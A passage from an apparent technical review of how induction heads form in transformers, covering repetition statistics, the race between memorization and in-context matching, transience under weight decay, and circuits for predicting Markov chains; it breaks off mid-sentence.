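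The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986. In cross-validation, most fits explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variation among held-out models. Model size had no significant effect. The fit included six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but all six used the same batch and context size, so the evidence above 350 million parameters comes from only one combination of the two.

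The formula predicts when an induction head forms, if one forms. None formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama and colleagues also kept the context size fixed and varied the share of text chunks that contained a repeated bigram. At 30 per cent, none formed. Above that, more repetition made the head stronger and its score rise faster, but had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began.

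Aoyama and colleagues next separated two aspects of repetition. Suppose a text contains "Barack Jones" and later "Barack" again. *Frequency* is the share of all tokens that, like the second "Barack", repeat an earlier token. *Reliability* is the probability that the repeated token is followed by the same token as before, here "Jones". They generated sequences of 64 tokens from the bigram statistics of web text, set the frequency and reliability in the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 models on different combinations.

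Induction heads formed above a fairly clear boundary, which they fitted as

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

If half of all tokens are repeats, a reliability of about 0.20 is enough for an induction head to form. The required reliability rises to about 0.37 when 10% of tokens are repeats and about 0.89 when 1% are. These values lie on the curve where the fitted score is one half, so weaker heads can form somewhat below it.

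Reliability matters more than frequency. In a dataset with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9 per cent of tokens complete a repeated pair. Swapping the two values gives the same 9 per cent, but an induction head formed only in the first case. This makes sense, because copying the token that followed the earlier occurrence is right nine times out of ten in the first dataset and once out of ten in the second.

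Aoyama and colleagues then replaced the web-text statistics with artificial Markov chains to test what else about language might matter. They varied three properties: whether the next token depends on the current one, whether tokens fall into categories with similar successors, and how unevenly the tokens are distributed overall. When the next token didn't depend on the current one, no induction head appeared by the prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures showed partial copying in these models. When frequency and reliability were both 0.1, no chain produced an induction head.

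Categories and the overall distribution made a difference only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, an induction head formed on only one dataset, which combined categories with a Zipfian distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and a long tail is rare. No induction head formed on a dataset with categories and nearly the same entropy but a Gaussian distribution. This is a hint about natural language, but it comes from a single combination of frequency and reliability.

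### Repeating within a sequence and across sequences

The idea that this sort of repetition favours in-context learning predates these experiments. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, then an unlabelled one to label. In "bursty" sequences, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times. Each character kept its label throughout training, so a model could either memorize the label or look it up in the sequence. The test used new characters with randomly assigned labels.

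Making sequences burstier and increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 each improved accuracy on this test and reduced how much the model memorized. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many characters, and it sometimes faded with further training. Chan and colleagues did not examine the circuits involved, but burstiness and variety seem to affect induction heads in different ways.

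Musat and colleagues calculate both effects for a simplified two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. If the relevant pair appears $b$ times in the context, each occurrence contributes the same signal to the induction circuit, while the contributions of irrelevant pairs cancel out on average. The circuit's gradient is then about $b$ times as large as with one occurrence, if the context contains far more than $b$ pairs.

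Pairs that recur across sequences have the opposite effect, because the model can store them in its weights. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries that are rare tokens with no stored partner, and let $f_v$ be the probability that a common token has a different partner from its usual one. Once the model has memorized the usual partners, the induction circuit receives only a fraction

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_v$$

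of its former gradient. If 10 per cent of queries are rare and common tokens change partners 5 per cent of the time, this comes to 0.145, or about a seventh. The result assumes a large vocabulary, nearly orthogonal treatment of different tokens and fixed value-output matrices, so the exact fraction won't carry over to real models. It does offer an explanation for the pool experiment, though. In a small pool every pattern recurs, so memorization can remove nearly all of the error that would otherwise train the induction head. A larger pool takes longer to memorize and leaves that error in place for longer.

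Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out how repetition affects the time a model takes to learn where to attend. Their toy model receives $T$ random vectors of dimension $d$. It has to attend to the relevant one, which appears $B$ times, and apply a linear map to it. Let $w$ be how much of the map the model has learned, and $a$ how far the relevant vector's attention score exceeds the others. Both start at zero, and early in training

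$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda(1 + a), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \lambda w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{B}{\sqrt{d}\,T}.$$

At first only $w$ grows, because $a$ gets no gradient while $w$ is zero. The output therefore has to improve before attention can, as in the calculation by Bietti and colleagues. After that, growth in either $w$ or $a$ speeds up the other, so a long plateau ends in a sudden improvement. The plateau's length is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, so doubling the number of copies shortens it about as much as halving the sequence length.

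The toy model has no induction head, because its attention scores are tied to fixed positions. Zucchet and colleagues therefore also trained four-layer transformers on a lookup task, in which the model is given a list of token pairs and must predict the partner of one of the tokens. They drew new pairings for every sequence. In some runs, the queried token appeared several times within the sequence. In others, the same two tokens were queried more often than the rest across the training set. Repetition within sequences sped up learning by a factor of up to four, and repetition across sequences by a factor of up to two, as measured on test data with neither kind of repetition.

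The second speedup is consistent with the pool experiment because the two datasets repeat different things. A frequent query in the lookup task has a new answer in every sequence, so the model can't memorize the answer and gets extra practice at finding it in the context. Repetition across sequences becomes harmful when the same answer returns with the token, as in Song and colleagues' pool, where a segment always has the same continuation.

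Too much repetition within a sequence can also hurt generalization. If the queried token appears several times and the others only once, the model can output the most frequent partner without matching anything. Chan and colleagues had blocked this shortcut by making both the queried character and a second character appear three times. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, too much repetition still sped up learning on the training data but lowered test accuracy.

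Longer sequences delayed learning in the lookup task. Without repetition, doubling the number of pairs made learning take nearly five times as many steps. In the web-text runs of Aoyama and colleagues, longer contexts sped up learning. They suggest that longer text gives the model more tokens per step and more repeated bigrams, which outweighs the greater difficulty of finding the right bigram. In the lookup task, each sequence still has only one question, so extra pairs mostly add distractions.

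In some of the heavily repetitive lookup runs, test accuracy began to rise late in training. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this recovery to the few sequences without repetition that remained in the data. If these runs had stopped earlier, they would have looked like permanent failures, and Song and colleagues' models with fewer than 740 patterns might also have recovered with longer training. Recovery would be harder for those models, however, because every repeated segment in their data came from the pool, so a model that had memorized the whole pool had little to gain from copying.

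## A solvable model of the race between memorizing and matching

The pool experiment left it unclear whether a small pool prevents an induction head from forming or only delays it. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, studied a simpler task in which they could calculate the answer. They explain the outcome as a race between memorizing the training items and matching them within the context. Both reduce the same error, and if memorization removes it early enough, matching never develops.

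Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, simplified the image-labelling task of Chan and colleagues and gave it to a network with two attention layers and a feed-forward classifier. Each sequence contained eight items, each followed by its label, and then a target item to label. Variety and burstiness again favoured in-context learning, which an induction head carried out. Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a model with two adjustable numbers, one for the previous-token head and one for the matching step. This model still reproduced how the outcome depended on the data.

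Reddy suggested that the network learns the two solutions independently, at different rates, until no error is left. More item classes would slow memorization, and more copies of the target's class in the context would speed up learning of the induction head. The later study turned this one possible interpretation of the results into equations.

### The task and its two tests

Before training, Nguyen and Reddy generate $K$ items, each a random vector of 63 numbers, and give each a random label of $+1$ or $-1$. A training sequence contains $N$ (usually 100) of these item-label pairs, followed by a target that repeats one of the $N$ items without its label. The network can therefore recall the target's label from its weights, or find the matching item in the context and read the label there.

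An item and its label share a single input vector, so the network doesn't need a previous-token head to attach each label to its item. One attention layer followed by a three-layer feed-forward network is enough. The attention layer only has to learn the matching, which is the second half of an induction head.

Two tests distinguish matching from memorizing. The matching test uses new items with new random labels, so memorized labels don't help. The memorization test uses stored items but leaves the target out of the context. Guessing gives 50 per cent on both.

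With 100 pairs in the context, the outcome changed sharply at around $K = 10{,}000$ training items. Networks trained on far fewer items did well on the memorization test and stayed near chance on the matching test, while those trained on far more showed the reverse.

### Two logits

To explain the switch, Nguyen and Reddy wrote down a reduced model. The feed-forward network sees only the target item $x$ and produces a logit $z_{\text{mem}}$ from memory. The attention head produces a second logit from the context, and the model adds the two:

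$$P(\text{label} = +1) = \sigma(z_{\text{mem}} + z_{\text{att}}), \qquad z_{\text{att}} = w\, \frac{\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_j \cdot x}\, \ell_j}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_j \cdot x}}.$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a logit into a probability, and $x_j$ and $\ell_j$ are the items and labels in the context. The attention strength $\beta$ determines how strongly the target attends to similar items, and the readout $w$ determines how much the attended label counts. The attention head has only these two parameters, while the feed-forward network keeps all its parameters.

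In high dimensions, $x_j \cdot x$ is close to 1 for the target's copy and close to 0 for every other item. The copy then receives a share $e^\beta/(e^\beta + N - 1)$ of the attention. With 100 pairs, that share is 1 per cent at $\beta = 0$ and about 97 per cent at $\beta = 8$.

Both numbers start near zero. At that stage the attention head moves the logit towards the correct label by $w e^\beta / N$ on average, because the other labels cancel out over many sequences. They don't cancel within a single sequence, so they also add noise with a variance of about $w^2/N$. The loss is then approximately

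$$L \approx L_{\text{mem}} - \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^\beta w - \frac{c_2 w^2}{2}\right),$$

where $L_{\text{mem}}$ is the loss of the feed-forward network alone. The quantity $c_1$ is the average probability that the feed-forward network gives to the wrong label of a stored item. It starts at one half and falls towards zero as the network memorizes. The factor $c_2$, between 0 and 1, sets the cost of the noise. Gradient descent on this loss gives two growth equations:

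$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^\beta - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^\beta.$$

As in the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, the readout has to grow before attention can, and a long plateau then ends in an abrupt jump. Matching accuracy in the full network follows the same pattern. The readout can start to grow because attention is slightly useful even when it is spread evenly. The target's label is one of the hundred in the context, so a majority vote over those labels would be right about 54 per cent of the time.

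Memorizing and matching compete through $c_1$, which multiplies both equations. If the feed-forward network has cut its average error probability from one half to one twentieth, matching grows at a tenth of its original speed. Until matching suddenly starts to grow rapidly, it has almost no effect on memorization, because the attention head's contribution to the loss is only of order $1/N$.

### Formation time

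The simplest case is an endless supply of new items, which makes memorization impossible and keeps $c_1$ at one half. Suppose that $w$ starts at zero and $\beta$ at a small value $\beta_0$. While $w$ is small, the term $c_2 w$ hardly matters. Dividing one growth equation by the other then gives $dw/d\beta = 1/w$, so $w = \sqrt{2(\beta - \beta_0)}$. Putting this into the equation for $\beta$ and integrating gives the formation time

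$$t_{\text{match}} \approx \sqrt{2\pi}\, N e^{-\beta_0}.$$

Time is proportional to the number of training steps. With $N = 100$, matching takes about 250 units to form if $\beta_0 = 0$, about 150 if $\beta_0 = 0.5$ and about 410 if $\beta_0 = -0.5$. Formation time is proportional to the context length but depends exponentially on the starting value $\beta_0$, which is set by the random initialization. If $\beta_0$ follows a normal distribution across runs, most runs finish fairly early and a few take very long.

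Nguyen and Reddy tested this on the full one-layer transformer instead of the reduced model. They generated new items at every step and trained about 100 networks for each context length. The median time to reach 95 per cent accuracy grew linearly with $N$, and the times had the predicted long tail.

### When memorization finishes first

With a limited stock of items, $c_1$ falls during training and the attention head's learning slows down. To account for this, one can add up the error that was available to the attention head:

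$$I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(s)\, ds.$$

While the feed-forward network's predictions are still at chance, $I_K$ increases by one unit per unit of time. As the network memorizes, $I_K$ increases more slowly. Matching forms when $I_K$ reaches $\sqrt{2\pi}\,N e^{-\beta_0}$. If $I_K$ levels off below that value, matching never forms.

For illustration, suppose the error decays as $c_1 = \tfrac12 e^{-t/300}$, so that $I_K$ levels off at 300, and let $N = 100$. A run with $\beta_0 = 0$ needs $I_K$ to reach about 251, which happens at about $t = 540$, more than twice as late as without memorization. With $\beta_0 = -0.1$, $I_K$ must reach 277, which happens at about $t = 770$. With $\beta_0 = -0.2$, it would have to reach 306, so the run never gets enough.

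Very late successes are rare in this example. A run forms matching after $t = 1{,}500$ only if its $\beta_0$ falls within a band less than 0.01 wide. The theory therefore predicts that near the threshold, some of a set of otherwise identical runs will learn matching fairly early, others will fail to learn it, and few will learn it late. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the threshold, where $K$ was roughly 9,700. As predicted, most either learned matching fairly early or hadn't learned it when training ended after about 450,000 steps.

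### The threshold and the context length

To predict where the threshold lies, one needs to know how the final value $I_K(\infty)$ depends on the number of items. The theory doesn't provide this, so Nguyen and Reddy measured it by training the feed-forward network alone on between 500 and 50,000 items. They found a power law:

$$I_K(\infty) \propto K^{0.7}.$$

Twice as many items therefore take about 1.6 times as long to memorize, in this measure. Setting the memorization time equal to the formation time gives the diversity threshold

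$$K^* \propto N^{1/0.7}\, e^{-\beta_0/0.7}.$$

The exponent $1/0.7$ is about 1.43, so doubling the context length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. If the threshold is 10,000 items with 100 pairs in the context, it should be around 27,000 with 200 pairs. As in the lookup task, the extra pairs are only distractions, which slow matching and give memorization more time.

To check the prediction, Nguyen and Reddy trained the full transformer with many combinations of $N$ and $K$ and found the threshold for each context length. The measured exponent was 1.41. This strongly supports the race model, because the 0.7 used in the prediction came from separate experiments with no attention head. The value 0.7 is specific to this feed-forward network and to items that all occur equally often.

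### Too little capacity or too little speed

A more obvious explanation for a diversity threshold is that the network runs out of room to memorize. In the reduced model, if the feed-forward network can't store all $K$ items, $c_1$ levels off above zero and $I_K$ grows without limit. Matching then always forms eventually, though it may take a long time. In this capacity-limited regime, the threshold is the smallest number of items that the network can't fully memorize.

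In the speed-limited regime, the network has the capacity to store every item, but matching forms before it finishes storing them. The experiments appear to be in this regime, since the feed-forward network alone could memorize 10,000 items almost perfectly, and the threshold was at about that number. The dependence on context length is further evidence, because the feed-forward network's capacity in this model does not depend on $N$.

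By this reasoning, longer training would reliably make the small-pool models generalize only if they couldn't memorize the whole pool. Both regimes can occur in the same model. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* identifies two thresholds in a two-layer transformer trained on Markov chains, one that depends on learning speed and another that probably depends on limited capacity.

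Unequal item frequencies can have the same effect as limited capacity. Under a Zipfian distribution, with frequency proportional to $1/\text{rank}$ or falling more slowly, rare items can account for so much of the loss that memorization never removes it. This would explain why Reddy's two-layer network, when class frequencies were proportional to $1/\text{rank}$, memorized the common classes and also learned an induction head, which it could use for the rare ones.

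### Why balanced labels make matching harder

The growth equations also imply that training can go in two directions if every context contains exactly 50 labels of each kind. A majority vote is then useless, and the signal that first made $w$ grow disappears. In the loss, $e^\beta w$ becomes $(e^\beta - 1)w$, which has a saddle point at $w = \beta = 0$. If both $w$ and $\beta$ become positive from there, the head learns to match. If both become negative, the target attends to everything except its copy, and the model predicts the opposite of the labels it attends to. This gives a correct but very weak signal, because the other 99 labels add up to the opposite of the target's label.

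When Nguyen and Reddy trained the full transformer on balanced contexts, far fewer runs learned to match, and the threshold was much higher. Some runs got stuck at intermediate solutions.

The earlier two-layer network had shown something similar. Each context normally contained only some of the 32 possible labels, and the network first learned to guess one of the labels in the context. The induction head formed after this slow phase. When Reddy put every possible label into each context exactly once, guessing this way gave no advantage, and only two of six runs learned the task. In both cases, a crude use of the context helps the network learn matching, and data that looks more carefully controlled removes this intermediate step.

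### Transience under weight decay

A network that has learned to match may lose this ability again. In the reduced model, once $w$ and $\beta$ are large, the loss is approximately

$$L \approx c_3\, e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2}.$$

The first term is the remaining prediction error. Its factor $c_3$ starts near 1 and falls as the feed-forward network memorizes. The factor $e^{-w}$ now makes memorization extremely slow but doesn't stop it. The second term is weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, here applied only to the readout $w$ with strength $\lambda$.

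Without weight decay, $w$ continues to grow and the network keeps the matching solution. With it, $w$ settles where the two terms balance:

$$w e^w = c_3/\lambda.$$

With $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, the balance is at $w \approx 9.3$ just after matching forms, when $c_3$ is near 1. It falls to 3.4 when memorization has reduced $c_3$ to $10^{-3}$, and to about 0.6 at $c_3 = 10^{-5}$. By then the feed-forward network produces large logits whose sign is arbitrary for a new item. These outweigh the attention head's output, so accuracy on new items falls to chance.

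In the full transformer, matching faded when Nguyen and Reddy trained for much longer and applied stronger weight decay to the attention head than to the feed-forward network. Increasing the decay on the attention layer made matching fade sooner, and in some runs with strong decay the network never learned to match.

They also derived a relation between the two test losses. Suppose that matching works and $w = 6$. On the matching test, the loss is about $e^{-6}$, or 0.0025. On the memorization test, the context contains no copy of the target, so the attention head picks the most similar item and copies its label at full strength. This is wrong half the time, and the average loss is about $w/2 = 3$, much worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss. The predicted relation is therefore

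$$L_{\text{memorization test}} \approx -\tfrac12 \log L_{\text{matching test}}.$$

After matching fades, the same formula should hold with the two losses swapped. The full transformer followed these curves closely in the runs where matching faded.

### Are the two solutions independent?

Nguyen and Reddy's reduced model assumes that memorization and matching produce separate logits that add together. They stress that they did not derive the model from the transformer. In the actual network, the attention head's output passes through the same feed-forward layers that do the memorizing, so the two may not stay separate. The model's successful predictions suggest that the assumption is good enough for this network.

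It seems to fail in at least one two-layer network. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained attention-only transformers on sequences with two labelled images and a third image to label. The networks first learned an induction circuit and later lost it. Its replacement still depended on the context, because the networks used their memory of the training labels to choose between the two labels they were given. During the transition, the second layer hardly changed, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position.

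Sharing the second layer also helped the induction circuit form. When Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so that only the context could give the answer, training plateaued for a long time. When they repeated this with second-layer weights from a finished run on ordinary data, the network learned quickly. The possibility of memorizing had therefore helped matching develop, so the two do more than compete to reduce the same error.

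They also explain transience differently. They stopped the induction circuit from fading by making the relevant context image identical to the image to be labelled, instead of another drawing of the same character. In the one-layer task, the copy is always identical, but matching still fades if weight decay on the attention head is strong enough, so an in-context solution may well be lost in more than one way.

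### From joined pairs to a full induction head

A complete induction head also has to learn which token came before which, and this may change how formation time depends on context length. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that formation time grows as $N^2$ for a simplified two-layer transformer. The readout forms in a time proportional to $N$, as before. The second layer then has to learn matching from a first layer that still averages over the whole context, which weakens the signal by another factor of $N$.

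Nguyen and Reddy also found linear growth in a two-layer transformer, but their task doesn't require a previous-token head. If formation time grew as $N^2$ and memorization time still grew as $K^{0.7}$, doubling the context would raise the threshold by a factor of about 7 instead of 2.7. This is only an extrapolation, because the proof assumes a different loss, starts all weights at zero and trains only three parameters.

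The reduced model also assumes that matching works on any item. Its score is $\beta$ times the similarity of two vectors, so once it works on old items, it also works on new ones. In the trigger task of the Shakespeare experiments, however, the network had to learn a separate entry for each character. The full one-layer transformer has little room to learn separate entries, because it must match thousands of items with a matrix that acts on only 63 item dimensions. A race between learning speeds can explain why matching forms, but whether the resulting circuit works on an unfamiliar token also depends on how the network represents its tokens.

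## Four strategies for predicting Markov chains

In the item-label task, a network could either memorize or match. Sequences from Markov chains allow more strategies, because the network can also use different statistics of the context. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Cole Gibson, Wenping Cui and Gautam Reddy traced a circuit for each of four strategies and tested what sets the two diversity thresholds in the Markov chain task.

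In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. For example, put three states *a*, *b* and *c* on a circle. A clockwise chain moves one step forward with probability 0.8, and stays where it is or moves one step back with probability 0.1 each:

| Current state | Next is *a* | Next is *b* | Next is *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| *b* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
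| *c* | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An anticlockwise chain moves back with probability 0.8 and forward with probability 0.1. Both chains spend a third of their time in each state, but the pair *ab* is common in one and rare in the other. Counting pairs of consecutive states can therefore tell the chains apart, while counting single states can't.

### Four ways to continue one sequence

Suppose a network has trained on only these two chains and now reads *a b c a b c c a b c a*.

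Single-state generalization ignores the current state and predicts from how often each state has appeared so far. Pair generalization looks at what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, as a statistical induction head does. Here *b* followed *a* all three times. Gibson and colleagues use Bayes' rule to give each strategy an exact form, and for pair generalization the result is

$$\hat\pi(j|i) = \frac{m_{ij} + 1}{n_i + C},$$

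where $m_{ij}$ is the number of times that $j$ has followed $i$, $n_i$ is the sum of these counts over all $j$, and $C$ is the number of states. The added terms keep the prediction cautious when there is little evidence.

The two memorizing strategies use the context only to work out which stored chain produced it, then predict from that chain's table. Single-state memorization identifies the chain from state frequencies, and pair memorization from pair frequencies.

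| Strategy | What it finds in the example | Probability of *b* next |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state generalization | 3 of 11 states are *b* | 0.29 |
| Pair generalization | *b* followed *a* 3 times out of 3 | 0.67 |
| Single-state memorization | Both chains fit equally well, so it averages their tables | 0.45 |
| Pair memorization | The clockwise chain fits about 134 million times better | 0.80 |

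Pair memorization gives the exact answer after only eleven states. But if the sequence comes from a new chain in which *a* usually follows itself, pair memorization still has to choose between two stored tables that both give *aa* a probability of 0.1. Pair generalization would adjust to the new chain as it counted more pairs.

With 128 stored chains, ideal pair memorization is close to its best performance after about 100 states, while ideal pair generalization needs around 10,000 states to become comparable. Memorization therefore achieves a lower loss on the training chains than even ideal generalization from the context.

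### The phase diagram

Gibson and colleagues used ten states and generated $K$ random transition tables before training, with $K$ between 8 and 1,024 in the main runs. Their transformer had two layers, each with an attention head and a feed-forward network. It trained for up to a million steps on sequences of up to 256 states, predicting the next state at every position. Each training sequence was new, so the network could memorize the chains, but memorizing individual sequences would have helped it little.

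The OOD test used new transition tables from the same distribution. The states and the sequence lengths stayed the same.

Throughout training, the network's predictions nearly always resembled those of one of the four ideal strategies. Plotting the closest strategy for each $K$ and each training step gives a phase diagram, which reproduces an earlier one:

| Number of training chains | Strategies in order of appearance |
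|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Single-state generalization, then single-state memorization, then gradually pair memorization |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | Single-state generalization, then abruptly pair generalization, and eventually pair memorization |
| Above about 7,000 (estimated) | Single-state generalization, then abruptly pair generalization, which lasts |

Every network starts with single-state generalization. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) describes the same plateau in transformers trained on Markov chains, and reports much faster training when single-state frequencies don't help with prediction. Its one-layer transformer never made the sudden jump to pair statistics. Gibson and colleagues also found that one-layer networks learned neither of the pair strategies, though the four phases still appeared after many other changes to the architecture and data.

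### Matching states or recognizing the chain

To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues treated the transformer as a graph in which each block sends vectors to later blocks. They replaced the vector on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They then switched off all the unimportant connections together and checked whether the remaining circuit still behaved like the whole network.

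In both single-state circuits, the first attention layer averages over all the states so far. In the generalizing circuit, the first feed-forward network turns this average directly into a prediction. In the memorizing circuit, both feed-forward networks combine the average with the current state to look up a row of a stored table.

Both pair circuits begin with a previous-token head. Finding one does not prove that a model has an induction head, because recognizing a memorized chain requires a previous-token head too. The circuits differ in the second attention layer. In pair generalization, this layer attends only to states that follow earlier occurrences of the current state, whereas in pair memorization it attends broadly to the whole sequence.

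The circuit for pair memorization has three parts, an encoder, a pool and a decoder:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

The first layer encodes each neighbouring pair of states as a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors into a task vector $\varphi_n$, which identifies the chain. The second feed-forward network, $\psi$, computes probabilities for the next state from the task vector and the current state.

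In the three-state example, an encoder could assign $+1$ to each step forward, $-1$ to each step back and 0 to each repeat. The average would approach $+0.7$ for the clockwise chain and $-0.7$ for the anticlockwise one. The encoder has to be nonlinear for this to work. If it added one vector for the first state and another for the second, the average would depend only on single-state frequencies, which are the same for both chains. The circuit therefore needs the first feed-forward network as well as the attention layers.

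Gibson and colleagues tested this interpretation by moving task vectors between sequences. They ran the network on a sequence from chain A, saved the output of the second attention layer, and substituted it for that layer's output on a sequence from chain B. The network then combined the current state from B's sequence with A's transition table. In the example, a network reading a clockwise sequence that ends in *a* would switch from predicting *b* to predicting *c* if it received the anticlockwise task vector. A statistical induction head could not switch tables in this way because it has no stored tables.

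The task vector could contain either the chain's identity or the pair frequencies measured in the context. Linear decoders recovered the identity well when $K$ was small enough for the size of the network. They never recovered the pair frequencies better from the task vector than from a vector optimized only for identity. The task vector therefore seems to work more like a label for a stored table than like a copy of the measured frequencies.

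The circuit is less clearly defined in networks trained on 64 or 128 chains. The traced connections alone didn't reproduce these networks' behaviour well, and each added connection helped only a little. Replacing the task vector still changed the predictions as expected, so the general mechanism probably holds, but the diagram leaves out part of what these networks do.

The induction circuit also differs from the textbook version in that its second attention layer reads mainly from the first feed-forward network instead of directly from the state embeddings and the previous-token head. All the test chains use the ten states from training, so the experiment can't show whether this circuit would match a new state.

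### The first boundary and the speed race

Near $K = 94$, networks with different random initializations split into two groups. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and the rest hadn't formed one after 50,000 steps. Nguyen and Reddy had seen the same split near the threshold in their task and explained it as a race.

The boundary might be where pair generalization becomes the better strategy, rather than the result of a race. As $K$ grows, single-state frequencies become less reliable for telling the chains apart, so single-state memorization gets worse. Beyond a certain $K$, pair generalization has a lower loss even on the training chains.

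To test the race explanation, Gibson and colleagues changed how fast the network learned each solution, one at a time. They first cut the gradient on the first layer's previous-token attention to a tenth. This changed the weight updates but not the predictions that a given set of weights produces. They also trained for ten times as many steps, so that they would not mistake a slow induction head for a missing one. The boundary roughly doubled, so networks trained on between about 94 and 190 chains now memorized, although the induction solution was still available and just as good.

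This is strong evidence for a race, because how quickly one part of the network learns affects neither the network's capacity nor the loss of any strategy. The shift is smaller than the tenfold change in the gradient, but the experiment slowed only one part of the induction circuit, and the second layer could still learn matching at its normal speed.

In the second experiment, they added a learned vector identifying the chain that produced each sequence to the input of the second feed-forward network. The network could then memorize tables without learning to recognize chains, and the boundary rose about tenfold. This fits the race explanation but is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because the change affects more than speed. Knowing the chain from the first state onwards also improves the best loss that memorization can reach.

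Gibson and colleagues explain the competition with a mixture of two predictions:

$$\hat\pi = g\,\hat\pi_a + (1-g)\,\hat\pi_b.$$

Training increases $g$ when circuit $a$ gives the true next state a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. The gradient for $a$ contains the factor $g$, and the gradient for $b$ contains $1-g$. If $g$ rises to 0.9 early in training, the factor for $b$ falls to 0.1, so $b$ learns slowly even if it would eventually have made better predictions. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, memorization slowed matching by removing the error they shared. Here, a small early advantage for one circuit also shifts the gradient toward that circuit, provided the network learns the weighting faster than it learns the circuits.

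### The second boundary and temporary generalization

Between the two boundaries, the network forms an induction head first but later replaces it with memorized transition tables. Training loss continues to fall slowly after the head forms, while the loss on new chains rises. A sequence of 256 states contains each state only about 26 times on average, so the head can only roughly estimate that state's ten transition probabilities. A network that has stored the exact table can predict the training chains more accurately.

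Transience therefore has a different cause here than in the item-label task, where it depended on weight decay. On Markov chains, memorization has an advantage on the training data.

This advantage lasts only if the network can store and retrieve enough tables. To estimate the limit, Gibson and colleagues measured the time $\Delta\tau$ between the formation of the induction head and the point at which the training loss fell below that of ideal pair generalization. They fitted

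$$\Delta\tau \sim (K_2^* - K)^{-2}, \qquad K_2^* \approx 7{,}000.$$

Ignoring an offset in the fit, a network trained on 4,000 chains would take about four times as long to reach that point as one trained on 1,000, and a network trained on 6,000 would take 36 times as long. A network trained on more than 7,000 would never reach it.

Another estimate comes from counting the chains on which the network beats ideal pair generalization. With more than about 256 chains, the network memorized only some of them, and a linear extrapolation of the memorized share reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates roughly agree, but both rely on extrapolation, and the share may never reach zero. A memory with a fixed number of slots, for example, would hold a smaller share as the number of chains grew, but always some. The training loss in these runs also kept falling slowly, so no finite run can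 show that a network would never start to memorize.

To find out what sets the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced version of the memorizing circuit. It receives neighbouring pairs directly and averages their encodings, so it needs no attention layers and can't form an induction head. They varied the depths of the encoder and decoder and the dimension of the task vector, again with sequences of up to 256 states. For each combination, they searched for the largest $K$ at which the circuit still beat pair generalization on the training chains.

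A deeper encoder made almost no difference. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered the limit about tenfold, from thousands of chains to around a hundred. The limit also grew roughly exponentially with the dimension of the task vector while that dimension was below 100, the number of possible pairs. Recognizing a chain thus seems relatively easy, and retrieving the right transition table from the task vector is the bottleneck.

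These results support a capacity limit, though they don't reproduce its value. The full transformer's decoder has only one hidden layer, like the weaker version of the reduced circuit, yet its estimated limit is in the thousands. The search also used runs of 400,000 steps, so some failures may reflect slow learning instead of a lack of capacity.

### Generalization without an induction head

More surprisingly, the reduced circuit also predicted new chains about as well as ideal pair generalization when it trained on very many chains and its task vector had at least about 100 dimensions. A vector of this size can hold the frequencies of all 100 possible pairs, and the decoder can learn to read out the row for the current state. Gibson and colleagues found the same four phases in the full transformer when they forced its second attention layer to average uniformly and the network's dimension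 was also around 100.

Success on unseen transition rules therefore doesn't prove that a network has an induction head. One also has to check its attention or intervene on the circuit. An induction head needs less space because it selects the relevant pairs before averaging, so it only has to represent ten frequencies at a time. The standard network, which had 64 dimensions, formed an induction head.

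### Formation time and context length

Above the first boundary, the time the induction head takes to form doesn't depend on $K$. How it depends on the context length $N$ varies between studies. To calculate this time, Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a model with two attention layers and only a few parameters. They trained this model on an endless supply of new chains of fixed length (1,024 states in the standard setting), and it made a single prediction at the end of each chain.

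Two small biases in the data cause the circuit to begin forming. The first favours the previous-token head. Averaged over random tables with ten states, a chain returns to its starting state after two steps about 10.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. The state before the current one therefore weakly predicts the next one, and attending to it slightly reduces the loss. This early benefit is unrelated to the reason the previous-token head is useful later.

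The second bias favours matching. The first layer initially averages over all earlier states. At a position right after an occurrence of the current state, this average contains slightly too much of that state, by an amount of order $1/i$ at position $i$. Summed over the sequence, these excesses grow like $\log N$. The second layer gives each position a weight of only $1/N$, so the matching strength $\beta$ grows at the rate

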